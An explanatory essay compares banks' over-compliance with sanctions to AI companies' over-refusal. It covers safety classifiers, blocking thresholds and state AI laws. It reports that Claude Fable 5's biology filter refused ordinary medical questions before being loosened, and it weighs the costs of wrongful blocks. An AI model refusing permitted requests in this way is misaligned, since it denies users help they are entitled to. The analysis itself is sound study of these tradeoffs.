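# Over-compliance and chilling effects from restrictions on dangerous AI capabilities

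## What over-compliance is, and which AI restrictions can cause it

Over-compliance means refusing permitted activity to avoid breaking a rule. The best-known cases involve banks. US sanctions on Iran exempt humanitarian imports such as medicine, yet Human Rights Watch (2019) reviewed correspondence in which two banks refused to authorise humanitarian transactions with Iran. Cases have begun to appear in artificial intelligence (AI) too. In 2026, a filter against biological misuse on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, also blocked ordinary medical questions.

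Aid agencies and United Nations officials have documented the banks' behaviour for years. The AI cases are newer and may not be the same. Banks that refuse payments for medicine face the threat of government penalties, but an AI company that refuses to answer a question about medicine may be following a law, an official order or only its own policy. The remedy depends on which of these led to the refusal.

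### The terms

In a glossary for humanitarian work, the Sanctions and Security Research Project (2024) describes over-compliance as a business avoiding trade, travel or investment that sanctions allow, because it fears breaking them. Douhan (2023), in *Secondary sanctions, overcompliance and human rights*, a report she wrote as a UN special rapporteur, counts not only outright refusals but also demands for onerous paperwork, extra fees and delays. Douhan criticizes unilateral sanctions in general, but one can use her list without sharing that view. In July 2021, Venezuela's development bank asked the Portuguese bank Novo Banco to send about $12.7 million to the Pan American Health Organization for medicine and supplies. The Intercept (2021) reported that Novo Banco had still not approved the transfer two months later. If the payment was lawful, that delay would count as over-compliance under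 Douhan's list.

De-risking is when a bank drops or refuses a whole class of customers or places instead of judging each case. AI companies do something closely similar when they block users in countries under international sanctions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists this blocking among its members' safeguards but concedes that sanctions lists often match actual threats poorly.

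An exemption permits activity that a sanction would otherwise forbid, such as aid or medicine sales. Some exemptions require an application. Others, such as the general licences issued by the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, can be used without applying by anyone who meets their terms. OFAC's guidance allows banks to process payments for medicine under these licences and to rely, within reason, on the information they have in the ordinary course of business.

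A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear a rule, its enforcement or its cost, even though nobody has refused them anything.

AI companies restrict dangerous help in two main ways. They train the model to decline certain requests, and they run a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model or its answers and blocks or diverts some of them. A classifier can estimate the probability that a text contains something harmful, and the company chooses the probability at which blocking starts. A lower threshold blocks more dangerous requests but also more innocent ones. Over-refusal is the refusal of a legitimate request, whichever mechanism causes it. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build these systems, acknowledges that filters may produce many false positives and block legitimate scientific queries.

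### What can look like over-compliance

A patient under sanctions may go without treatment because a firm was cautious, because an importer never placed the order, or because of the sanction itself. The first is over-compliance. For example, Human Rights Watch found that a European company refused to sell special bandages for people with epidermolysis bullosa, a disease that leaves the skin fragile and blistering, despite the humanitarian exemption. Saez, a European Union aid official, told Devex, a news outlet on international aid, that banks facing a bit of uncertainty also preferred not to take the risk, even where the wording of the exemption was quite clear.

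Sometimes, though, the bank has read the rule correctly. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, pointed out that the Treasury's general licence for medicine sales to Iran did not cover payments that directly or indirectly involved certain Iranian banks, which the US had sanctioned over terrorism and weapons proliferation. A bank that declined such a payment was complying with a rule that was too broad. Solving the problem required amending the exemption, because reassuring the bank would not have made the payment legal.

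Both problems can affect the same shipment. In September 2019 the US imposed further sanctions on Iran's central bank, which Human Rights Watch described as the last Iranian institution able to handle foreign exchange for humanitarian imports. A shortage of medicine is therefore weak evidence of over-compliance unless we also know what the rule allowed at the time and whether anyone tried to order the medicine. If a hospital never places an order, or a virologist has stopped asking a model questions, there is no refusal to count.

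Users often cannot tell whether an AI model's refusal comes from a policy that is too broad or from a classifier that blocks more than the policy requires. Suppose a model declines a question about how a virus enters cells. The company's policy may prohibit all such virology, in which case the classifier is working as designed. Or the policy may allow the question, and the classifier blocked it by mistake. The refusal can look identical in both cases. Over-refusal is therefore a broader term than over-compliance, because it describes what happened to the user without specifying which rule, if any, the company was trying to avoid breaking.

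### Who draws the line

Many limits on what AI models will answer about biology are company policy. All member firms of the Frontier Model Forum have frameworks that commit them to safeguards against large-scale misuse. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that Anthropic launched its most recent models with limits on biology research queries that someone could misuse. The company sets such limits, applies them and can change them. Limits that are too loose endanger the public, whereas a company that makes them too strict denies the user an answer and loses at most a customer.

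A government can also give an order to a single company. Officials decide what to restrict, and the company has to work out how the restriction applies to its products and users. The US government issued an export-control order of this kind in June 2026, after which two AI models became unavailable to everyone. A company in this position risks punishment if it serves someone the order excludes, but not if it mistakenly shuts out someone the order does not exclude, even though that person loses access.

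General laws are less specific. Legislators impose a broadly worded duty on every company of a certain kind, the companies turn it into policies and filters, and a regulator or attorney general may later decide that they did too little. How strongly this pushes companies to refuse lawful requests depends on what the statutes require.

### The laws in force in December 2026

No AI law in force in the European Union, at the US federal level, in California or in New York requires a company to refuse a particular request. The EU and California do require companies to deal with biological and cyber risks in a general way, and New York will too from 1 January 2027.

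| Law | In force | Duty concerning biological or cyber misuse | Duty to refuse particular requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Since 2 August 2025 | Assess and mitigate "systemic risks" | None; a voluntary code gives refusal training as one example of a mitigation |
| US federal statute | No general AI statute | None | None |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | None |
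| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a more detailed framework and comply with it | None |

The EU comes closest to asking AI companies to make their models refuse requests. The AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Act's recitals mention biological weapons and offensive cyber capabilities among these risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet this duty, though following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. A company that follows it must consider training its model to refuse harmful requests as one possible mitigation, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The company decides which requests count as harmful. In a statement that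 appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the drafting groups assumed that only about five to fifteen providers would fall under these duties.

California's law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is mainly a transparency law. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they approach catastrophic risk, including how they apply mitigations. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. One listed kind is a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon. Another is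 a cyberattack that the model conducts without meaningful human oversight, so help to a human hacker seems to fall outside that clause.

California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A company therefore cannot cite the definition as its reason for refusing a textbook question about anthrax.

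A company might, however, point to its own framework. Failing to comply with that framework is a violation that carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company that promised a broad biology filter and quietly narrowed it could be in breach. It may narrow the filter openly, but if that materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes a voluntary policy partly binding, and it has no matching penalty for refusing too much. For the smallest company the law covers, though, $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's revenue. By comparison, Douhan counted more than $556 million in settlements with OFAC over alleged sanctions violations in the first half of 2023 alone. Fear of fines probably explains less of an AI company's caution than of a bank's.

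New York's RAISE Act follows the same model. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* repeat California's thresholds and exclusion of public information, and the Senate's *Transparency requirements* make developers describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. Before the law took effect, legislators cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal in November 2026 and that a similar Illinois law starts in 2027. The think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

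No federal statute set general rules for private AI systems as of 4 November 2026, according to a Chinese-language news report (張, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, 2026). Bettelheim and Owens describe the federal system as voluntary consultations between AI companies and officials. A 2023 executive order required developers to report large biological models to the Department of Commerce, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025 (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*). A December 2025 order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted by the law firm DWT in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

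The state laws may also miss many current models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), noted that this is consistent with the company's Mythos and Fable models having taken more. If they did, California's framework duty applies to those two families and to few other Claude models of that year. For the rest, these state laws leave Anthropic to decide whether to use a biology filter.

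### Why biology is hard to sort

Restrictions are hard to apply to individual biology questions because much of biology is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. A vaccine developer needs to know how a virus infects cells and which mutations let it escape the immune system, and someone trying to make the virus more dangerous would want the same information. A laboratory that makes an antitoxin has to work with the toxin. Drug designers predict which molecules are poisonous so that they can discard them, but the same kind of prediction can be used to find poisons. Pannu and colleagues note that researchers have already explored using computers to design more toxic molecules.

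A bank can at least check the names on a payment against a list, but Pannu and colleagues think lists of dangerous pathogens are a poor guide to what an AI model can do. They accept that these lists draw bright lines and remain useful for controlling access to whole organisms. But modern biotechnology uses parts of organisms to confer new traits, so the danger isn't confined to listed species. A filter that looked for listed names would block a doctor's question about treating plague and might allow a question about making an unlisted virus more transmissible. Pannu and colleagues recommend testing for capabilities instead, starting with those that could lead to a pandemic, and using "a scalpel rather than an ax". However, they are writing about evaluating models before release. Sorting live questions one at a time is harder, because a single question reveals so little about the project behind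 it.

Dangerous questions are probably a tiny share of all biology questions, since Pannu and colleagues observe that scientists can do almost all biological research at minimal risk to society. This makes it even harder to catch the dangerous questions without flagging many innocent ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one biology question in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99% of dangerous questions and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. Out of 100,000 questions, it would flag about 1,000 innocent ones and, nearly always, the dangerous one. Raising the cut-off for flagging would spare many of the innocent questions but increase the chance of missing the dangerous one.

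More context helps, but it does not always settle whether a use is legitimate. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which it had disrupted use of its models that could have supported biological weapons development. Two involved gain-of-function research, in which scientists enhance a pathogen to understand it better. Bettelheim and Owens report that the company considers intent difficult to determine, especially when sophisticated actors hide their motives, and believes safe access will require information about the user's account and institution. Collecting and checking that information costs money, as does building a more precise filter. Samwald and colleagues concede in the EU Code that reducing biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities" takes more technical effort than blunter methods.

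## Why firms refuse more than the rules require

A firm that refuses lawful business may simply have worked out that the customer isn't worth the risk. Take a bank that a charity has asked to send money abroad for medicine. The bank earns a margin m on the payment. It has to spend c on checking that the payment is lawful, and it runs a chance q that the authorities will penalise it anyway, in which case it loses F. On average the risk costs the bank q times F, so it gains from making the payment only if

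m > c + qF

In an invented example, the fee is $200 (all of it margin, for simplicity), checking costs $150 and the penalty is $5 million. The bank keeps $50 after checking, which is 1/100,000 of the penalty, so it will refuse unless it believes q is below 1 in 100,000. The patient's need doesn't affect this calculation, because the bank earns the same $200 fee whether the money buys aspirin or chemotherapy.

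### What the bank is weighing

Checking can cost far more than $150. *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex* (2025), a book chapter on how companies respond to sanctions, describes a hypothetical bank considering whether to take on a charity in Afghanistan. The bank sends the charity long questionnaires and researches it in public sources, which can take weeks or months. It wants proof that the Taliban are not involved in the charity's work, even indirectly. It screens every transaction against lists of sanctioned names, and staff check possible matches by hand. Senior managers must approve the account, perhaps after asking lawyers for an opinion. Even then, the correspondent banks that relay the money abroad may stop a payment to ask questions, or begin to see the bank itself as risky.

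The staff who decide have their own reasons for caution. Auditors test high-risk business more often, and the results can count in managers' performance reviews. A compliance officer who recommends the charity takes a personal risk and probably gets little credit if nothing goes wrong, so the officer may advise against it even when the bank would gain.

Penalties can be large even for a technical breach. In 2016 PanAmerican Seed, an Illinois company, settled with OFAC for $4.32 million over flower seeds it had exported to Iranian distributors. OFAC observed that the exports were likely eligible for a licence, but the company had never applied for one.

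Banks mostly have to guess the chance of a penalty. Suppose q were exactly 1 in 100,000. A bank that had made 100,000 such payments would still have a 37% chance of a clean record, so it could not tell from its own experience whether q was above or below that level. It has to judge from what happens to other banks, and that can be frightening. According to *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex*, US agencies had collected more than $15 billion in sanctions penalties from financial institutions in the years before the nuclear agreement with Iran, $8.9 billion of it from BNP Paribas. When John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, met major European banks in May 2016 to promote business in Iran, few took up the idea. Some had signed settlements that forbade them to take on any new high-risk business.

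Some evidence suggests that banks weigh profit against these costs. *Financial sanctions*, an article in The Conversation, describes an analysis of German banks' foreign lending from 2002 to 2015. Banks in Germany sharply reduced their positions in countries under sanctions, while their branches and subsidiaries abroad on average increased lending relative to the parent banks. The contrast was greatest for affiliates in countries outside the Financial Action Task Force, the body that sets international standards against money laundering. These affiliates expanded their business with sanctioned countries by an average of 95% relative to German banks inside the task force's area. That fits the inequality, since checks are likely to be cheaper and enforcement weaker in such places. But the study can't separate the effect of cheaper checks (c) from that of weaker enforcement (qF), and it covers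 lending in general, not payments for aid.

Some refusals look more like mistakes. One US digital payments company listed 30 "sanctioned" countries and regions in its terms of service, although comprehensive US sanctions applied to only seven of them. Another listed 42. Both shut out Ethiopia, a country of 120 million people in which the US sanctions list named three individuals and two entities. *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex* attributes most clauses of this kind to a misunderstanding of the law, but says the companies may instead have chosen to give up dozens of small markets rather than spend time working out what the law required. A clearer rule would help in either case, but lower fines would do little for a company that has misread the rule.

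### Which term each remedy changes

If the bank in the invented example believes that q is 1 in 50,000, the expected penalty is $100 and the total cost is $250, so the bank would lose $50 by making the payment. Remedies that could close the gap include safe harbours, which protect firms from punishment if they meet stated conditions, and comfort letters, in which an authority gives an assurance that it does not regard a described activity as a violation or does not intend to act against it.

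| Remedy | What it changes | What it takes for the bank to serve |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Lowers q, but its conditions may raise c | q below 1 in 100,000, if c stays at $150 |
| Comfort letter | Lowers q, if the bank trusts it | q below 1 in 100,000 |
| Clearer general licence | Lowers c, and probably q | c below $100, if q stays the same |
| Smaller penalty for honest mistakes | Lowers F | F below $2.5 million |
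| Higher fee or a subsidy | Raises m | m above $250 |
| Penalty for unjustified refusal | Makes refusing costly | An expected penalty above $50 per refusal |

Making checks cheaper may not be enough to change the bank's decision. If the bank believed that q was 1 in 20,000, the expected penalty alone would be $250, and it would refuse a $200 fee even if checking were free. It might still accept a fee high enough to cover the risk it sees, and *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex* notes that some banks charge such customers much more. The charity then pays the higher fee out of money meant for aid.

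### What vague rules add

The example treats q as fixed, but a firm can often lower it by being more careful than the law requires. How much extra care is worthwhile depends partly on how clear the law is. In *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984), Craswell and Calfee challenged the usual assumption in the economics of law that people know exactly how much care they must take. They set out the mathematics in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) and developed the argument in a journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986). They concluded that uncertainty can make firms either too careful or not careful enough.

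One of their illustrations is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. It can reduce the risk by running fewer trains or spending more on devices that catch sparks. The law requires "reasonable" care, but the railway doesn't know how much care a court will consider reasonable. The chance that a lenient court won't make it pay for the fires reduces its incentive to take care. But each extra precaution also makes the court less likely to find it liable, which increases that incentive.

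Suppose the railway is already taking the amount of care that is best for society. Let L be the damage it can still expect to cause, and P the chance that a court will make it pay. One more precaution would reduce the damage by a small amount ΔL and the chance of liability by ΔP. For small changes, the railway will take too much care if

L × ΔP > (1 − P) × ΔL

The left side is what the railway saves because it is less likely to be held liable. The right side is the part of the prevented damage that it could have expected not to pay for anyway.

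Suppose expected damage is $100,000 and the chance of liability is 40%, so the railway expects to pay $40,000. One more precaution would cost $10,000 and prevent $10,000 of damage, so society would gain nothing from it. If the precaution also cut the chance of liability to 30%, the railway would expect to pay 30% of $90,000, or $27,000. It would over-comply, because spending $10,000 would save it $13,000. If the chance fell only to 35%, the precaution would save the railway $8,500, and it would skip it. It might skip some worthwhile precautions for the same reason.

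Whether firms over-comply depends heavily on the penalty for a slight breach. In the railway example, a liable firm pays for all the damage, so the bill jumps from nothing to the full amount. Calfee and Craswell show that if the firm instead pays only for the damage beyond what the law allowed, uncertainty leads only to under-compliance, because a slight breach costs almost nothing. Sanctions penalties like PanAmerican Seed's are closer to a jump. Where the jump is already causing over-compliance, Calfee and Craswell find that penalties should be smaller than the raised ones economists had often recommended to make up for offenders who escape, and in some cases smaller than the harm itself.

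Firms have good reason to want clear rules even when they don't over-comply. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that this is why large companies lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules if they are clear. A narrow exemption that a bank can understand may therefore get more medicine delivered than a generous but unclear one.

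The legal theory of chilling effects rests on much the same reasoning. Schauer (1978) gave the leading account for speech in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*. As Penney (2022) explains in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Schauer argued that rational people must allow for the possibility that a court will get it wrong, even when they know their conduct is lawful. Defending a case also costs money, whoever wins. Schauer called a chilling effect benign when a law deters what it is meant to deter, and invidious when it deters activity that the constitution protects.

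Penney objects that many experiments have found people don't weigh costs and benefits as deterrence theory assumes, and that people often don't know what the law says. Penney thinks pressure to conform to social norms explains more, and that a threat directed at a particular person chills more than a general one. The objection seems weaker for banks, which employ people to weigh costs and benefits, than for a scientist deciding whether to type a question about a virus.

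US courts offer uncertain help to people who are deterred from speaking. *Chill*, an article in the Texas Law Review, points out that the Supreme Court has never set a test for when a claim of chilled speech is enough to bring or win a case. Such cases also concern government action, so they offer little help to a user whose request an AI company has refused under its own policy.

### The same choice for a filter

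An AI company has to decide which requests its filter should block. Let p be the chance that a given request is harmful, B the benefit of answering a benign one and H the harm of answering a harmful one. Answering brings an expected benefit of (1 − p)B and an expected harm of pH. Blocking is right when the harm is larger, which is when

p > B / (B + H)

The same formula exists in medical theory, where it gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Here the disease corresponds to a harmful request, and treatment to blocking it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit the formula to Pauker and Kassirer, though they note that few doctors use it in practice.

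Suppose a benign answer is worth $10 and a harmful one does $1 million of damage on average. Society should then block any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. The company, however, may weigh things differently, because it does not receive all the benefit or bear all the harm:

| What the company receives and bears | Its B | Its H | It blocks when p exceeds about |
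|---|---|---|---|
| All the benefit and all the harm | $10 | $1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| A tenth of the benefit, all the harm | $1 | $1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| All the benefit, a hundredth of the harm | $10 | $10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A tenth of the benefit, a hundredth of the harm | $1 | $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A company that receives only part of the benefit blocks too much only if its share of the benefit is smaller than its share of the harm. In the last row, the company keeps little of the benefit but bears even less of the harm, so it blocks less than society would want. California's $1 million penalty, for example, is only 0.1% of the $1 billion in damage that can make an incident catastrophic under the state's law. If legal penalties were the only consideration, AI companies might block too little. A company that blocks widely probably has other reasons, such as fear for its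 reputation or real concern about the harm.

An AI company that is unsure about a request can find out more about the user. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two thresholds for the chance of disease and says doctors should test further when a patient falls between them. An AI company could likewise answer the safest requests, block the most dangerous and check the user before deciding on the rest. Checking costs money, as it does for a bank, so it makes sense only where the result might change the decision.

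B and H are also less stable than they appear in the formula. Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* examines how much evidence an authority should demand before it punishes someone. More opportunities for benign acts are a reason to demand more evidence, and greater harm is a reason to demand less. But Kaplow warns against treating the losses from each kind of error as constants, because they depend on how people respond to the standard. If a filter blocks too many biologists, some will stop asking, and the company will then log fewer wrongful blocks even though the loss to research has grown.

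### Half a million refusals

The same comparison of B and H applies to a whole filter. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and the filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 500,000 benign ones, so only about one in 5,300 blocked requests is harmful.

This filter may still be worth having. A flagged request is about nineteen times as likely to be harmful as the average request, 1 in 5,300 rather than 1 in 100,000. If a benign answer is worth $10, the blocked answers cost users $5 million. The filter is then better than no filter if answering a harmful request would do more than about $53,000 of damage on average.

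In biology the damage could be far greater. If each harmful answer had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, H would be $1 million, and the filter would prevent $95 million of expected harm at a cost of $5 million. A cruder filter that blocked half of all benign requests would cost users $50 million and still be better than none. On these numbers, society itself should want a company to refuse millions of innocent questions, so a high refusal rate does not prove over-compliance.

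The conclusion depends heavily on the guess about H. If the chance were 1 in 100 million, H would be $10,000, and the original filter would prevent less than $1 million of harm at a cost of $5 million. It is hard to see what data could distinguish those two probabilities. People who agree about how often a filter errs can therefore disagree about whether the company should use it.

Even a catastrophic H does not justify every block. A company that could catch the same 95 harmful requests with a better filter and only 75,000 wrongful blocks has no good reason to accept 500,000. H also varies between questions. Anyone can look up what a cell membrane does, so answering adds almost no danger, and the formula supports blocking only if the request is almost certainly harmful. The company's best defence for blocking such a question is that its filter can't yet tell it apart from a dangerous one.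 How often models refuse ordinary biology questions is therefore less informative than which ones they refuse and whether a better filter was available.

Handing a flagged request to a less capable model, known as a fallback, reduces the harm from wrongful blocks. According to IT之家's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), which relayed tests by The Verge, an older model fully answered nearly all the basic questions that Claude Fable 5 refused. Users who got those answers lost only the difference between the two models, but a researcher whose problem the older model couldn't solve would lose more.

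According to the same article, the company's explanation was that malicious users might exploit the new model's research ability. If this concern about H, rather than about a fine, was the real reason, the wide blocking was a precaution that might have been excessive but would not be over-compliance in the sense that applies to banks.

### How a bank's incentives differ from an AI company's

A bank loses a fee each time it refuses a payment, but an AI company may lose nothing at first. Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 only to paying subscribers, according to The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026), and a subscriber on a flat fee pays the same whether or not the model answers a question. The company loses money when refusals drive the subscriber away, so its margin is better measured per customer than per question.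 A drug company that pays for thousands of researchers to use the model would be costly to lose and could probably negotiate for better access. A student has much less leverage over an AI company, just as a charity that sends a few payments a year has much less over its bank.

Rivals also matter more in AI than in banking, because someone whose question one AI model refuses needs to find only one other model that will answer. A payment may have to pass through several banks, and any of them can stop it. Lenders also spread caution through contracts, which often forbid borrowers to use a loan for any business that involves a sanctions target, even where the law allows it. Competition gives AI companies a reason to fix over-refusal, but it can also push them to loosen useful filters. And if a rival would answer the same dangerous request, blocking it prevents less harm.

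An AI company can quickly correct mistakes in rules it sets itself, but it can't change a direct government order on its own. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported on 7 August that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%. Banks likewise have to wait for governments to change sanctions, and may hold back even then. After the Taliban took power in August 2021, the US Treasury issued licences for aid to Afghanistan within weeks and three more in December, yet some companies reportedly remained reluctant.

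Even after its correction, Anthropic continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. It may have had good reason, since H is probably highest there. But these fields have far fewer users than general biology and medicine, so a company that responds mainly to complaints and cancellations would hear less about its mistakes in them.

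## What sanctions show about unused exemptions

In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from all its asset freezes. An asset freeze stops people and groups on a sanctions list from using their property and forbids anyone to give them money or goods. Nearly two years later ICVA, a network of aid organisations, asked non-profits whether the exemption had helped. Spencer and Alderson (2025), in *Financial access challenges specific to non-profit organisations, notably local and faith-based organisations*, report that 80% of respondents knew about the exemption, but only 10% had noticed any change in their difficulties transferring funds. More than half were unsure whether it had affected their work.

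### The route of one payment

Suppose a European charity wants to buy antibiotics for a clinic in Houthi-controlled Yemen. The Houthis are under sanctions, and although an exemption covers the purchase, at least six parties can still stop it.

A donor can stop a charity from using a sanctions exemption by setting stricter terms in the grant. *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions* (Debarre, 2024) reports that some donors' contracts demand more than the law does. Some require the charity to check the final recipients of aid against sanctions lists, which aid organisations refuse to do because it conflicts with humanitarian principles. A few development donors have dropped this demand since 2022, but others have not.

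A charity may decide not to try to use a sanctions exemption. According to the Stimson Center, a US think tank, many aid agencies find sanctions law so complex that they pull out of a country altogether, often saying they lack the staff and expertise to deal with it.

If the charity goes ahead, its own bank may hold the payment. Spencer and Alderson describe compliance systems that often flag a transfer when its text combines the name of a high-risk region with a word such as "Islamic" or "Muslim". In a Muslim Charities Forum survey of its members, 68% had struggled to open a bank account and 42% had at some point lost banking services completely. A representative of a women-led Syrian peacebuilding group told Spencer and Alderson's meeting that the group had set up in several countries but managed to open only one account.

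The next obstacle is the correspondent bank, which relays the money abroad. CSIS's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* points out that the charity is not this bank's customer and often has no way to contact it. Jaeger's *Overcoming derisking of humanitarian payment channels to regions impacted by sanctions* reports the views of an advisory group with members from 15 international financial institutions. The members admitted that correspondent banks ask for different kinds of evidence, and that the resulting queries take time and can undermine confidence inside the banks.

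The receiving bank in Yemen needs enough cash to pay out and a foreign bank that will keep an account for it. Then the supplier has to agree to sell, and someone has to ship and insure the goods. *Time to act* (Moret, 2021) lists food and medicine companies, shippers, insurers, couriers and technology producers among the businesses that over-comply. A bank's caution may also leave a supplier unpaid after delivery. *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report* (Merrick, 2025) quotes an aid worker in the Middle East who said that local vendors came to the field offices and demanded payment at gunpoint because banks had held up the money.

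Small chances of refusal add up along such a chain. If each of the six parties independently went ahead 95% of the time, only about 74% of payments would result in a delivery. Making one party completely reliable would raise that to 77%, while raising all six to 99% would bring it to 94%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why a charity gains little by winning over its own bank, and why a rule that everyone in the chain trusts could achieve much more.

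### What the surveys counted

Most of the evidence on refusals comes from asking the people involved, because banks rarely publish the payments they turn down. The World Bank's *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015) surveyed banks and national banking authorities on whether large banks had been closing, between 2012 and mid-2015, the accounts they kept for banks abroad. Twenty of 24 large international banks completed the survey, along with 170 of 433 local and regional banks and 91 of 137 national banking authorities.

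Fifteen of the 20 large banks had reduced the number of these accounts, and slightly more than half of the authorities had seen a decline affecting banks in their country. These shares do not represent banks worldwide, because the researchers chose many of the respondents where they already suspected a problem.

Respondents who had seen a decline could give several reasons for it:

| Reason given | Banking authorities (44 answered) | Large international banks (20) | Local and regional banks (130) |
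|---|---|---|---|
| Low profit | 64% | 80% | 46% |
| Bank's general appetite for risk | 55% | 85% | 37% |
| Concern about money laundering or terrorist financing | 48% | 95% | 19% |
| International sanctions | 7% | 90% | 8% |

The answers on sanctions probably differ so much because the groups were describing different things. Large banks were explaining why they had left a whole range of countries, including some under sanctions. Local banks in the Caribbean, the region with the worst losses, were explaining why they had lost their own accounts, and they may not have known the reason. The World Bank notes that large banks don't always tell the banks they drop their real reasons.

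Even the 90% figure does not measure over-compliance, because the survey did not separate banks that had to close an account from banks that closed one to be safe. It also counted accounts, whereas the charity in the Yemen example cares about payments. More than half of the local banks said they had found a replacement or some other arrangement, and only 6% said they could not. Some of the replacements cost much more. The withdrawal therefore made many customers' payments slower or more expensive without stopping them.

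*The Humanitarian Gap in the Global Sanctions Regime* (Mallard, Sabet and Sun, 2020) draws on about 80 interviews with compliance officers at global banks, sanctions specialists and financial regulators, and uses Iran as its main case. International guidance tells banks to take a "risk-based" approach, judging each customer or payment by the danger it poses. Many of the interviewees said that banks had largely given this up for Iran and adopted a "zero-risk" approach, even to payments for food and medicine. A respondent to the World Bank's survey similarly complained that banks really had "a fear based approach".

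This is stronger evidence than complaints from aid agencies, because some of the people describing the excess caution worked in the banks' own compliance departments. The banks were cautious because US authorities had investigated more than 27 banks, most of them European, and HSBC alone had paid $1.92 billion. Mallard and colleagues add that regulators were unwilling to share responsibility for deciding which payments were lawful. Until November 2019, companies outside the US could not apply to the US government for specific permission to sell humanitarian goods to Iran, so a European exporter who was unsure whether the general exemption covered a sale had no official way to find out.

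Moret reviewed more than 40 initiatives and research projects on de-risking and interviewed over 30 specialists between early 2018 and early 2021. Her documented cases include Iran, Syria, North Korea, Afghanistan, Venezuela, Cuba, Sudan and Yemen. The review is strong evidence that over-compliance isn't limited to one country or to banks. But neither a collection of problem cases nor interviews with people who work on the problem can show how often it occurs.

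### Standing permission

Moret recommended standing exemptions in all sanctions regimes, and noted that the idea had often met political opposition, including in the Security Council. At that time aid groups often needed permission for each programme or case. The UN had, however, exempted aid from its Somalia sanctions in 2010, and it did the same for Afghanistan in December 2021, four months after the Taliban took power.

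On 9 December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664 by fourteen votes to none, with one abstention. It applies to all current and future UN asset freezes. Payments, goods and services necessary for humanitarian aid or basic human needs "are permitted and not a violation" if they come from the kinds of organisation the resolution lists. According to the *Res. 2664 Interpretive Note* (2023) from HLS PILAC, a Harvard Law School programme on armed conflict, UN member states now have a duty to permit this conduct. That duty falls on governments, and the quoted rule allows banks to use the exemption without requiring them to.

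Governments then changed their own sanctions, which often matter more to banks than the UN's. On 21 December 2022 the US Treasury added general licences to most of its sanctions programmes, including those on Hamas and the Houthis. The licences authorise transactions by non-governmental organisations and sales of food, medicine and medical devices. The EU has put humanitarian exemptions into 34 of its 41 sanctions regimes, and 31 of them copy the UN wording exactly. Britain applied the exemption to UN sanctions in February 2023, but by November 2024 it had not adopted a general one for its own sanctions.

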